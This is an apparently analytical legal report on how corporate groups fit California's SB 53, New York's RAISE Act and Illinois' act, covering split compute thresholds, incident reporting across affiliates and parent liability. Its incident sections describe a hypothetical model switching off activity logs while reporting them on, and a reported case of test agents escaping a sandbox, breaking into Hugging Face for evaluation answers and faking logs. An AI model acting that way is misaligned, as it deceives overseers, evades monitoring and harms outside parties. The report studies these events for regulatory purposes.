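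Every frontier developer must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A large frontier developer must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The example group earned $10 billion, twenty times the revenue threshold, but its revenue matters only if one of its companies is a frontier developer.

Under a literal reading of the compute test, none of the entities is a frontier developer. The finished model took 1.2×10^26 operations to train, which makes it a frontier model, but neither Research LLC nor Tuning LLC used more than 10^26 itself. The definition of a large frontier developer supports this reading, because it includes the phrase "together with its affiliates" and the compute test does not. Courts often treat such a difference as deliberate.

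On another reading, Tuning LLC is a frontier developer. The compute test uses the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original training run without specifying who must have carried it out. Only the later changes must be ones that "the developer applies". Tuning LLC applied reinforcement learning to an existing model, so on this reading Research LLC's 8×10^25 operations count toward Tuning LLC's total, bringing it to 1.2×10^26.

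This reading catches too many companies. A start-up that downloaded an open model trained with 2×10^26 operations and fine-tuned it for a few hundred dollars would also count as a frontier developer. The legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and it probably included the words "the person has used" to protect such firms.

Parent is a better candidate. If Parent planned the whole project and the two LLCs carried it out on its behalf, a court could treat the LLCs as Parent's agents and their compute as used by Parent. The start-up would stay outside the law. However, owning a subsidiary does not by itself make it an agent, so the state would need evidence of who gave the instructions, and the group holds that evidence.

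The act directs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", which supports a purposive reading over a literal one. One of those purposes is to get timely and accurate information about the most advanced models. It would make little sense if a developer could avoid the law by dividing a project between two wholly owned LLCs while keeping the same chips and engineers in place. But the act carries civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and courts hesitate to penalise a company for something the statute's text does not cover. For two subsidiaries with one owner and a planned handover, the purposive argument looks stronger than the literal one. It is much weaker if the second company has other owners or took over the model only after the first had finished.

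The gap also narrows as models grow, because splitting the work helps only while every company stays at or below 10^26 operations. A model trained with 10^27 would need at least ten companies. Moving Tuning LLC to another state would probably not help, because SB 53 is not expressly limited to developers based in California, according to *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison of the two states' acts by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

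A second gap concerns deployment. A frontier developer's report on a new model is due when it deploys the model, which means making it available to a "third party". Suppose a court decides that Tuning LLC is a frontier developer, and Tuning LLC hands the model to Services Inc., a sister company that sells access to the public. The act does not define "third party", so it is unclear whether the handover is a deployment, or whether the later sales count as Tuning LLC's own.

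### The meaning of "person"

Much of this would be settled if "person" could mean several companies working together, but SB 53 does not define the word. The act is part of California's Business and Professions Code, whose general provisions apply unless the context requires otherwise. In Justia's *2009 California Business and Professions Code* (2009), those provisions contain no general definition of "person" either, but they do provide that the singular includes the plural. A lawyer for the state could therefore read "a person who has trained" as "persons who have trained" and add the two LLCs' operations together.

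The developer's lawyer would answer that the code defines "person" chapter by chapter, sometimes more broadly. The unfair competition chapter's definition, in Casemine's *Cal. Bus. & Prof. Code § 17201*, covers corporations, partnerships and "other organizations of persons". The structural pest control chapter's definition, reproduced in Justia's *2011 California Code* (2011), goes further by covering companies "or any combination thereof". California legislators thus had wording for treating several companies as one person but did not use it for AI developers.

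They had also used such wording in an AI bill a year earlier. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, defined "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert" (AGORA, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Under that definition, Research LLC and Tuning LLC could have counted as one person. The bill's separate fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 operations would not have covered them, even though Tuning LLC used 4×10^25, because it applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. Research LLC's model, at 8×10^25, was too small to be covered.

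The phrase's absence from SB 53 is weak evidence of intent, because SB 53 was a new bill and nobody had to strike the phrase out. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) lists the ways the legislature had narrowed the bill, including dropping independent audits and raising the revenue threshold from $100 million. It mentions changes to "various definitions" but does not mention groups of companies.

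### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed the amendment that finalized it in March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). That amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's compute test almost word for word, including the phrase "the person has used". But it also defines "person" to include any "group of persons acting in concert".

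In New York, then, Research LLC and Tuning LLC can together be one person that used 1.2×10^26 operations. The act does not define "acting in concert", but two companies with the same owner that train one model in sequence, under a plan, are an easy case. Chips LLC is a harder case because, although it leases all its processors to Research LLC and may know what they are for, a company that leases out equipment does not usually act in concert with its customer. Whether Chips LLC is included does not change the compute total, because the test counts the operations a person used, regardless of who owned the machines.

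Illinois took the same approach in an act that also takes effect in January 2027. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that passed the state senate omits the words "the person has used" and covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". That makes it easier to treat Tuning LLC alone as the developer, but it also increases the risk that the act covers the start-up with the downloaded model. The enacted text also covers groups of persons acting in concert.

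A group active in all three states may therefore have duties in New York and Illinois for a model that, on the literal reading, nobody has to report in California. The difference may matter little in practice, since a developer that must publish a safety framework for New York has little reason to resist publishing it for California.

### Official guidance

California has not said how to treat corporate groups. *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the California Department of Technology's official page on the definitions, repeats them. The department invited public comments until 1 June 2026 and must recommend any changes to the legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. As of August 2026, the entry for this report in the state's list of agency reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, showed none filed.

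The department has to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law will apply to it, and whether outsiders can verify that it does. Both criteria favour a rule that counts compute across a corporate group, because a company can currently change whether the law applies by moving work to an affiliate, and outsiders would not see the move. However, the department can only recommend such a rule. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, but the legislature removed this power, according to the Assembly committee's analysis. If the courts read the compute test literally, only new legislation can extend it to groups.

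New York's supervisors have more discretion because the new office in the state's Department of Financial Services may write rules to implement the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting requirements. The office could explain what "acting in concert" means, or ask each large developer which companies contributed compute to a model.

### The lapsed federal reporting rules

For a little over a year, the federal government required reports on compute. In October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the president demand information from industry. Companies developing or planning to develop a model trained with more than 10^26 operations had to report on its training, its security and the results of safety tests. The threshold was 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Anyone who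 acquired, developed or possessed a computing cluster that could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power.

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have turned these demands into quarterly reports. It would have applied to "US persons", meaning individuals and organisations under US jurisdiction, including companies formed under American law. President Donald Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the proposal never became a binding rule.

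The cluster duty matters more for corporate groups because it applied to whoever held the processors. Chips LLC owns processors and Research LLC possesses them under a lease, so at least one of them would have had to report a large cluster, regardless of Parent's stake in Chips LLC. But the duty could miss a large training run done slowly on a smaller cluster. Suppose Chips LLC owns 20,000 processors, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Their combined capacity is 2×10^19 operations per second, a fifth of the threshold. At 40% average utilization, they would take 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to perform Research LLC's 8×10^25 operations. With 100,000 processors, the same run would take 23 days and the cluster would reach the threshold.

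The group in this example could therefore have stayed below both federal thresholds if the government counted each company's training separately. The 2024 proposal referred to a "training run" of more than 10^26 operations, which left unclear whether pretraining in one company and reinforcement learning in another counted as one run or two.

Congress may replace the state laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft in 2026 that would, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, stop states from specifically regulating the development of AI models for three years. That could suspend the RAISE Act, including New York's definition of a person. The draft would also count an entity as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in gross revenue. Unless that figure included affiliates' revenue, Research LLC, which has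 no outside revenue, would not qualify even if it did all the training.

### Counting by project

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting compute by starting with the project and then identifying who took part. It defines a developer as the entity that undertakes the creation of a model, and adds that one developer can consist of several legal entities in formal partnership. This definition is meant to stop companies from splitting a project to stay under a threshold.

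Under SB 53, the compute total covers the original training run and later changes to the model. Casper and colleagues would also count everything technical the developer did along the way, including generating training data, training a "teacher" model whose answers the final model learns from, and running versions the developer later abandoned. Their main example is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with a reported development cost of under $6 million. That figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the stronger model that served as its teacher. Casper and colleagues also criticise guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for allowing developers to leave out discarded branches and repeated computations.

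Suppose Research LLC also spent 10^25 operations on generating data and 2×10^25 on a run that it abandoned. SB 53's count for the finished model would probably stay at 1.2×10^26, while Casper and colleagues' count would be 1.5×10^26. The wider count makes it harder to hide work in a separate company, because a data-generation or teacher-model subsidiary would also be part of the project.

The proposal would exempt two kinds of compute. One is compute used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that developers don't cut back on safety work to stay under a threshold. The other is compute behind open models and datasets that the developer got for free from someone else. Research LLC could exploit the second exemption by publishing its half-finished model openly for Tuning LLC to download. To prevent this, the proposal suggests counting the compute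 behind anything the same developer released recently, for instance within six months before the new project began, and treating formal collaborators as the same developer.

The word "formal" weakens the definition. It works best for independent companies that sign a contract to build a model together, a case that an ownership test would miss. Sister companies may need no contract, since their common parent can tell both what to do. Research LLC pays Tuning LLC for its work, so they probably have an agreement, but a group that wanted to avoid the rule could do without one. A sound definition would cover companies linked by either contract or control. It would also need a period longer than six months, because a group could wait out six months.

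Casper and colleagues accept that some figures will be estimates, for example when a developer queries another company's closed model and cannot know how much compute the queries used. They would require an itemised report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption. They would also set a separate threshold for spending, which could catch a project whose compute was hard to trace.

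### Why consolidated accounts miss compute

An auditor could not get the total training compute from Parent's consolidated accounts alone, even though they combine its subsidiaries' finances. The accounts would show what the group paid for computing, but not how many operations it bought, which model those operations trained, or which subsidiary ran them.

How the payments appear in the accounts also depends on the contract. If Research LLC leases specific processors for several years, it generally has to record the lease on its balance sheet as an asset and a debt under American accounting rules. If it rents cloud capacity that the provider can move between machines, the contract is usually a service, and the accounts show only an expense. Payments for the same 8×10^25 operations could be recorded either way. Renting can also put the machines and the training in different corporate groups,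 as with Anthropic's rental of SpaceX's Colossus clusters.

xAI's leases with Valor are a large example. Reuters reported in May 2026 that there were three of them, worth about $20.2 billion in total. Valor's founder, Antonio Gracias, is on SpaceX's board. SpaceX's debt to related parties tied to Valor was about $9 billion on 31 March. The two amounts may differ because some payments were for later years or for equipment not yet in use. Neither can be converted into operations without knowing the type and number of processors and how heavily xAI used them.

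The test for whether a company must consolidate a vehicle that owns its chips has nothing to do with training. American accountants first ask whether the vehicle is a "variable interest entity", which roughly means that it has too little equity to finance itself without further support, or that its shareholders lack the usual powers and risks of owners. If it is, the company that must consolidate it is the one that both directs the activities that most affect the vehicle's economic results and bears potentially significant losses or receives potentially significant gains. Otherwise, the holder of a majority of the votes normally consolidates it.

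For Chips LLC, the activities that matter most are probably buying processors and, when a lease ends, re-leasing or selling them. If the outside investors make those decisions, Parent does not consolidate Chips LLC, even though Parent's subsidiary is the only customer. Parent might have to consolidate it if Parent controlled the resale and guaranteed the processors' value at the end of the lease, but an ordinary promise to pay rent would not usually be enough. Research LLC uses the same processors for the same training in all of these cases.

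Local records can be filed under a company that few people would connect with the developer. In 2025 the health department of Shelby County, Tennessee, issued CTC Property LLC the air permit for gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis. A permit search for "xAI" or "SpaceX" could miss it. Such permits are useful to auditors because the power a site can generate limits how many processors it can run.

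### Records that could reveal the total

The records needed to reconstruct a training project exist, but several companies hold them.

| Record | Likely holder in the example group | What it can establish | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training logs | Research LLC and Tuning LLC, each for its own stage | Number of processors, hours and progress of each run | The other company's stage |
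| Lease and delivery records | Chips LLC and Research LLC | Type and number of processors | How much Research LLC used them |
| Cloud bills | Tuning LLC and its provider | Hours and type of capacity | Which model it trained |
| Saved copies of the model | Research LLC and Tuning LLC | That Tuning LLC started from Research LLC's model | The compute behind each copy |
| Electricity bills | Whoever runs the site | A ceiling on what the machines could have done | Who used them and for what |

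An auditor can connect the two halves using saved copies of the model's weights, which developers make at intervals during training. A digital fingerprint of each file shows whether two copies are identical. If the last copy in Research LLC's records matches the first in Tuning LLC's, the auditor knows that the 8×10^25 and 4×10^25 operations belong to one model. This works even if the companies have different tax numbers, owners or names.

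An auditor can then check each company's figure in two ways. The first is to multiply the number of processors by their top speed, the share of that speed they achieved and the length of the run, as in the calculation for the 20,000 processors. The second is to estimate the total from the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. Pretraining a standard model, which uses all its parameters on every token (a fragment of a word), takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. A model with a trillion parameters trained on 13.3 trillion tokens would have needed about 8×10^25 operations. If the total calculated from the logs is half that, part of the training probably took place somewhere else.

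Adding up the entities' totals can count the same compute more than once. Chips LLC, Research LLC and an outside cloud provider may all record the same hours of machine time, the owners as capacity supplied and the user as capacity consumed. Accountants avoid double counting by cancelling sales inside the group, but that method fails when the supplier is outside it. A simpler rule is to count each operation once, under the model it trained, and to note separately who ran the job and who owned the machine.

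Neither California nor New York requires a developer to publish its total training compute. A report on a new model must include its release date, languages and intended uses, but not a compute figure. A company that decides it is below the compute threshold files nothing, so the state has no calculation to check. New York's office could by rule require the figure from the large developers that register with it, but a group that put itself below the threshold by wrongly counting its companies separately would not have registered.

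## Reporting incidents when knowledge is spread across a group

Frontier developers must report certain failures of their models to the government, and the deadline usually runs from when the developer learns of the failure. If the developer is a single company, it counts as knowing about a failure once an employee notices it, and the deadline starts running then. In a corporate group, the employee may work for a company that has no duty to report, and the company with the duty may not hear about the failure for weeks.

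### Duties and deadlines

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will follow on 1 January 2027. The EU AI Act's reporting duty applies to providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The Act sets no fixed number of days for reporting, but a voluntary code of practice does.

| Law | Who receives the report | What starts the clock | Deadline |
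|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California Governor's Office of Emergency Services | "Discovering" the incident | 15 days |
| RAISE Act | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it has | 72 hours |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Becoming aware that the model was involved | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |

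If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police.

The states require reports only of a "critical safety incident". The text of SB 53 on the legal site CounselStack lists four kinds. Three of them require actual harm:

- someone gains access to the model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
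- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and does harm. This means a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind of incident requires no harm. It occurs when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. New York uses the same four categories, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*.

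Lawyers expect the New York deadline to be hard to meet. In Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, Marian Waldmann Agarwal of Morrison Foerster pointed to the chaos that usually follows an incident. Vivek Mohan of Gibson Dunn advised developers to set up internal channels that bring incidents to management in time. In a corporate group, those channels have to connect separate companies.

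### Deception discovered by a sales company

Suppose Research LLC alone trained the example group's model, so it is clearly the frontier developer. On 1 March, staff at Europe Ltd notice that the model has been switching off activity logs during customers' sessions and reporting that the logs are still on. They tell their manager, who files a support ticket with Services Inc. Research LLC's safety team reads the ticket on 20 March.

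If Research LLC "discovers" the incident when its own staff read the ticket, its report is due in California on 4 April and in New York on 23 March. If the law treats Europe Ltd's knowledge as Research LLC's, the deadlines were 16 March and 4 March, and Research LLC missed both before its staff read the ticket.

It is also unclear whether this is a critical safety incident. To count, the deception must be "against the frontier developer" and undermine that developer's controls or monitoring. If Europe Ltd owns and runs the logging system, the model has deceived a reseller, not the developer. The state could argue that Europe Ltd monitors the model on Research LLC's behalf, but it would need a contract or other evidence. The deception must also indicate a higher catastrophic risk, and Europe Ltd's staff probably can't judge this because Research LLC has the test results.

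Europe Ltd has no duty to report under either state's law, because it did not train the model. Its staff could use California's public reporting form, but under CounselStack's text the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which concern a developer's own employees, may not help Europe Ltd's staff, and New York's act has no such provisions.

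European law may not fill the gap, even though the discovery took place in Europe. The AI Act defines a serious incident by its harm, such as death, damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. Switching off logs would probably not qualify unless it led to such harm.

### When one company's knowledge counts as another's

American agency law generally treats a company as knowing what an employee knows if the information matters to that employee's job. If a safety engineer at Research LLC sees the model deceive its monitors, the law would generally treat Research LLC as knowing about it, even if the engineer tells nobody.

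Courts sometimes add together what several employees know and treat the total as the company's knowledge. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports that federal law required for such sums. A federal appeals court upheld the bank's conviction and accepted that its knowledge included everything its employees knew between them. Later courts have been reluctant to use this reasoning to prove bad intent, but a duty to report an incident is similar to the bank's duty to report the withdrawals.

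However, the bank was one company. Common ownership alone does not usually make one affiliate's knowledge count as another's. There are several ways to bridge the gap:

- **Agency.** If Research LLC has appointed Europe Ltd to monitor the model for it, what Europe Ltd learns while monitoring generally counts as known to Research LLC.
- **Shared staff.** If a person works for both companies, information from one job can count in the other when it matters to both. But courts usually presume that someone who holds posts at a parent and a subsidiary is acting for the subsidiary when doing its work, as the US Supreme Court noted in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998).
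- **Disregard of the separate companies.** A court can treat two companies as one if their owner has abused the separation, but this is rare.

On the facts given, Europe Ltd only sells access, so Research LLC has a good argument that it learned of the deception on 20 March. If a single safety team served the whole group, the argument would fail, because that team would also work for Research LLC.

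New York's law partly closes this gap. The reporting period can start as soon as a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot gain time by putting off a formal decision. This helps with delay inside Research LLC but not with facts that never reach it. The law also defines a person to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which might help more. But the developer is the person that trained the model, and a company that only sold it later may not have acted in concert with anyone to train it.

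### Whether a sister company is a "third party"

Under SB 53, developers must report incidents whether or not they have released the model. They must publish a report on a new model only when they deploy it to a "third party", a term the act does not define. Large frontier developers also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months.

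Suppose Research LLC lets engineers at Services Inc. use an unreleased model to write software. If Services Inc. is a third party, Research LLC has deployed the model and must publish a report. If it isn't, the use is internal and the public isn't told about it.

The act's text slightly favours treating Services Inc. as a third party. Services Inc. is a separate legal person, and the legislature defined "affiliate" for the revenue test but did not exclude affiliates from "third party". But the act contrasts deployment with internal use, and most people would call work by a sister company's engineers internal. Business contracts also often exclude affiliates from "third parties". Giving the model to Tuning LLC for more training would not be deployment on either reading, because the act exempts access given mainly for developing or evaluating a model.

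The worst outcome would be for Research LLC to use both readings at once. It could tell the public that it had not deployed the model, on the grounds that Services Inc. is part of the same corporate group, and also leave Services Inc.'s work out of its confidential summaries, on the grounds that Services Inc. is a separate company. California could prevent this by stating that use by an affiliate must count as either deployment or internal use.

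*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies problems with regulating internal use that arise even when the developer is not part of a group. The paper defines internal deployment as use exclusively within "the developing organization", which leaves open whether an organisation can be several companies. Both state laws require large developers to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the term. The confidential summaries need not include the underlying test data. Kwon and Casper also point out that a regulator may need to know about an internal system before it has the power to ask about it.

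A corporate group makes that problem worse, because the developer may never have assessed how a sister company uses its model. California's reporting schedule offers little protection, because the developer can choose another "reasonable schedule" and notify the office in writing, according to a provision quoted on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. In New York, the state's office must agree to any other schedule, as Davis Polk explains.

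### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks by using software tools) that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were looking for the answers to ExploitGym, an evaluation of how well they could find and exploit security flaws. OpenAI's technical report attributes the intrusion mainly to a research model that only a small number of OpenAI staff used and that the company never intended to release. Kwon and Casper were concerned about this kind of system, and SB 53 would not have required a public report on the model.

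The timeline below combines OpenAI's report, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and Reuters' reporting as summarised in Engadget's *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents used a software repository as a message board, and some reached the internet without permission | An internal OpenAI team |
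| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert that responders traced to the message board | OpenAI's on-call staff, who let the evaluation continue |
| 9–13 July | Agents tried to escape the test environment, then attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face, which contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised what had happened |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the break-in | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to check whether its own data was affected | Neither company is known to have made the connection |
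| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems | OpenAI staff, who saw no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and contacted the company again | Both companies |

When OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence on 20 July, Hugging Face reported that its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI made its role public soon afterwards.

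OpenAI is not publicly known to have filed a report under SB 53, and the state did not think it had to. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified that the break-in "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. New York's act was not yet in force. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, but it does not say whether these included the EU's AI Office. The EU code's five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches could have applied, at least to GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercially available model that also took part in the attack.

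KQED attributed the lack of a California report to the law's requirement of death, injury or catastrophic harm, and to its exception for safety evaluations. Neither explanation quite fits the fourth category of incident, which requires no harm and exempts only evaluations designed to elicit deception. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking. Mission Local reports that the research organisation METR found agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. METR published this on 26 August, more than two weeks after Snow testified. The question is closer than the official's answer suggests, although the state could still argue that the incident did not show a materially higher catastrophic risk, since the damage was far below $1 billion.

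If the events had been reportable, the deadlines would have depended on when OpenAI "discovered" them. If it discovered them with the alert on 27 June, California's deadline would have been 12 July, during the attack on Hugging Face. New York's 72 hours would have ended on 30 June, nine days before the escape attempt that Reuters dated to 9 July. If OpenAI discovered them only on 20 July, the deadlines would have been 4 August in California and 23 July in New York. The earlier discovery date is hard to defend on the alert alone, because the staff who handled it did not recognise how serious it was. It becomes more plausible if a court combines what those staff knew with what the other team had seen in May, as the court combined employees' knowledge in the Bank of New England case.

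Outside investigators have not established who knew what. METR and Redwood Research, another safety research group, examined the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed not to assess how well OpenAI had responded. California's attorney general has more power to find out and, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, has subpoenaed the company.

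### Narrow definitions and company boundaries

The Hugging Face case is poor evidence about the effects of corporate structure. The missed warnings went to different teams at OpenAI, and nothing published shows that one OpenAI company failed to pass them to another. One way to test whether corporate structure is the cause is to imagine the whole group as a single company. OpenAI would still have had no duty to report, on the state's reading, because the definition of an incident would be just as narrow. In the Europe Ltd example, merging the companies would start Research LLC's clock on 1 March, so the boundary between them does cause that delay.

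A broader definition would cover cases like Hugging Face. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both of California's bills, told Mission Local that he believed the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the incident. OpenAI has also asked for a stronger law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. But a broad definition can cover too much. The RAISE Act as first signed required reports of incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Michael Borgia of Davis Wright Tremaine told Cybersecurity Law Report that even a very small increase might have been enough. New York then adopted California's narrower categories.

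However broad the definition, Research LLC cannot report what only Europe Ltd knows. Closing that gap requires a rule about passing information between companies.

### Notice rules for banks and listed companies

US banking regulators adopted such a rule in 2021. A bank must notify its main federal regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has seriously disrupted its business, or is reasonably likely to. The rule also covers companies that provide certain services to banks, such as processing payments. If an incident has disrupted those services for four hours or more, or is likely to, the company must tell a contact person at each affected bank as soon as possible.

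The provider has to pass the information on to the bank, but its own knowledge does not start the bank's 36-hour clock, so nobody needs to argue about whether the law treats that knowledge as the bank's. An AI law could likewise require any company that sells, hosts or monitors a frontier model to tell the developer promptly about signs of deception or loss of control. Europe Ltd would then have had to notify a named person at Research LLC in early March, and could not have relied on a support ticket. This duty would need a different trigger from the banking one, because a model can deceive its monitors without interrupting any service.

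The SEC's 2023 rule on cyber incidents requires a listed company to disclose an incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. The company may not unreasonably delay that decision. The rule covers information systems that the company owns or uses, and companies assess materiality for the consolidated group, so a listed parent may have to disclose an incident at a subsidiary. Separate SEC rules require the chief executive and finance chief to certify that they have set up controls to bring them material information from consolidated subsidiaries.

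If Parent were listed, it would therefore need a way to get information from Europe Ltd. But its executives could choose not to disclose missing logs there, on the grounds that investors would not care about them at a company with 2% of the group's sales. Their certification would not cover Chips LLC unless Parent consolidated it. The banking approach could cover Chips LLC if the AI version included companies that supply processors, because the duty depends on the service a company provides, regardless of who owns it.

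## Assigning liability within a group

A parent company does not normally owe its subsidiary's debts, even if it owns every share. Suppose Europe Ltd sells the example group's model to a hospital network, and the model causes $1 billion of harm by shutting down computers that patients depend on. If a court orders Europe Ltd to pay, the victims can collect its $50 million of assets. Parent loses its investment in Europe Ltd but keeps the rest of the group, including Services Inc. and its $9.8 billion of annual revenue.

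The victims can also sue any other company in the group for its own wrongdoing. Research LLC might be liable for training the model carelessly, but it has no outside revenue, and the victims would need its records to show what it did wrong. To collect from Parent or Services Inc., they need legal grounds to hold that company liable too.

### Routes to the parent's money

American law has six main ways around the separation between companies.

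| Route | What the claimant must prove | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Piercing the corporate veil | The owner ran the company as an extension of itself, and respecting the separation would allow fraud or serious injustice | The owner, for the company's debt |
| The parent's own conduct | The parent itself did or directed the harmful act | The parent, for the harm it caused |
| Agency | The subsidiary agreed to act for the parent and under its control, and the harm arose from that work | The parent |
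| Guarantee | The parent promised to pay this debt, and the subsidiary has defaulted | The parent, but only to the creditor it made the promise to |
| Fraudulent transfer | The company moved assets to keep them from creditors, or gave them up for too little when it was in or near insolvency | Whoever received the assets, up to their value |
| Statutory joint liability | A statute makes group members answer for each other, and the company meets its ownership test | Every member of the group |

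Courts rarely pierce the veil just because a company is short of money. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hit by a New York taxi sued William Carlton, who held shares in ten companies that each owned two cabs and carried only the minimum insurance of $10,000 per cab. The state's highest court held that thin assets and minimum insurance did not make Carlton liable. The pedestrian had to show that Carlton ran the business as his own, for example by moving personal money in and out of the companies. The court treated a claim that the ten companies were one enterprise as a separate matter, which would have reached the other eighteen cabs but not Carlton's own money. In the example group, such a claim could reach Services Inc. without reaching Parent.

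*Fletcher v. Atex* (1995) shows how much control a parent can have over a subsidiary without becoming liable for it. People with repetitive stress injuries sued Kodak over keyboards made by Atex, formerly its wholly owned subsidiary. Kodak had managed Atex's cash centrally and approved its major spending, and Atex's brochures described it as a division of Kodak. A federal appeals court, applying Delaware law, treated all this as normal for a parent and its subsidiary. A shared brand and centrally managed cash would therefore not be enough to make Parent liable for Research LLC.

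In *Kinney Shoe v. Polan* (1991), a federal appeals court made Lincoln Polan personally pay the rent his company owed on a sub-lease. The company had no capital of its own, held no meetings and never elected officers. AI developers employ lawyers to keep minutes and file accounts, so few of their subsidiaries are likely to look like Polan's company.

A parent's own conduct is often a more promising basis for a claim. In *United States v. Bestfoods*, the federal government wanted a parent company to pay for cleaning up its subsidiary's chemical plant in Michigan, under a law that makes the "operator" of a polluting site liable. The Supreme Court held that supervising a subsidiary does not by itself make a parent the operator of its plant, but that the parent would be liable if it had managed or directed work related to the pollution, such as waste disposal. The court sent the case back for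 more fact-finding, partly because one of the parent's managers, who had no job at the subsidiary, had played a prominent role in dealing with the plant's waste.

Suppose Parent's head of safety has no post at Research LLC but orders its engineers to turn off monitoring during a training run. A claimant could argue that Parent itself caused any harm that followed. If Parent's board had only approved Research LLC's annual budget, that would be much weaker evidence. *Bestfoods* interpreted one environmental statute, but courts ask a similar question in ordinary negligence cases. The answer depends on records of who made each decision.

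Owning a company does not by itself make it the owner's agent. If Services Inc. appoints Europe Ltd to sign contracts on its behalf, those contracts can bind Services Inc. That appointment would not make Parent liable for everything Europe Ltd does.

A parent company's liability is easiest to prove when it has guaranteed its subsidiary's obligations, because it has agreed to pay. Banks and landlords can insist on a guarantee before they deal with a subsidiary, but a patient whose hospital uses the subsidiary's model has no opportunity to ask for one.

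Fraudulent transfer law stops an owner from emptying a company to avoid its creditors. If Tuning LLC sold the model's weights to Services Inc. for $1 after an accident, the victims could ask a court to undo the sale or make Services Inc. pay what the weights were worth. State laws typically allow four years to challenge such a transfer. Dividends that a healthy company paid before anything went wrong are usually safe from challenge, unless they left it with assets that were unreasonably small for its business. For an AI company, that exception raises the difficult question of how likely a $1 billion accident has to be before owners should keep money in the company to cover it.

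Statutory joint liability requires the least proof about how the group behaved. Under US pension law, companies linked by at least 80% ownership are each liable for the whole shortfall when an underfunded plan ends. A similar rule for AI accidents would cover Parent and its four wholly owned subsidiaries, but not Chips LLC. EU competition law likewise makes parent companies pay some of their subsidiaries' fines.

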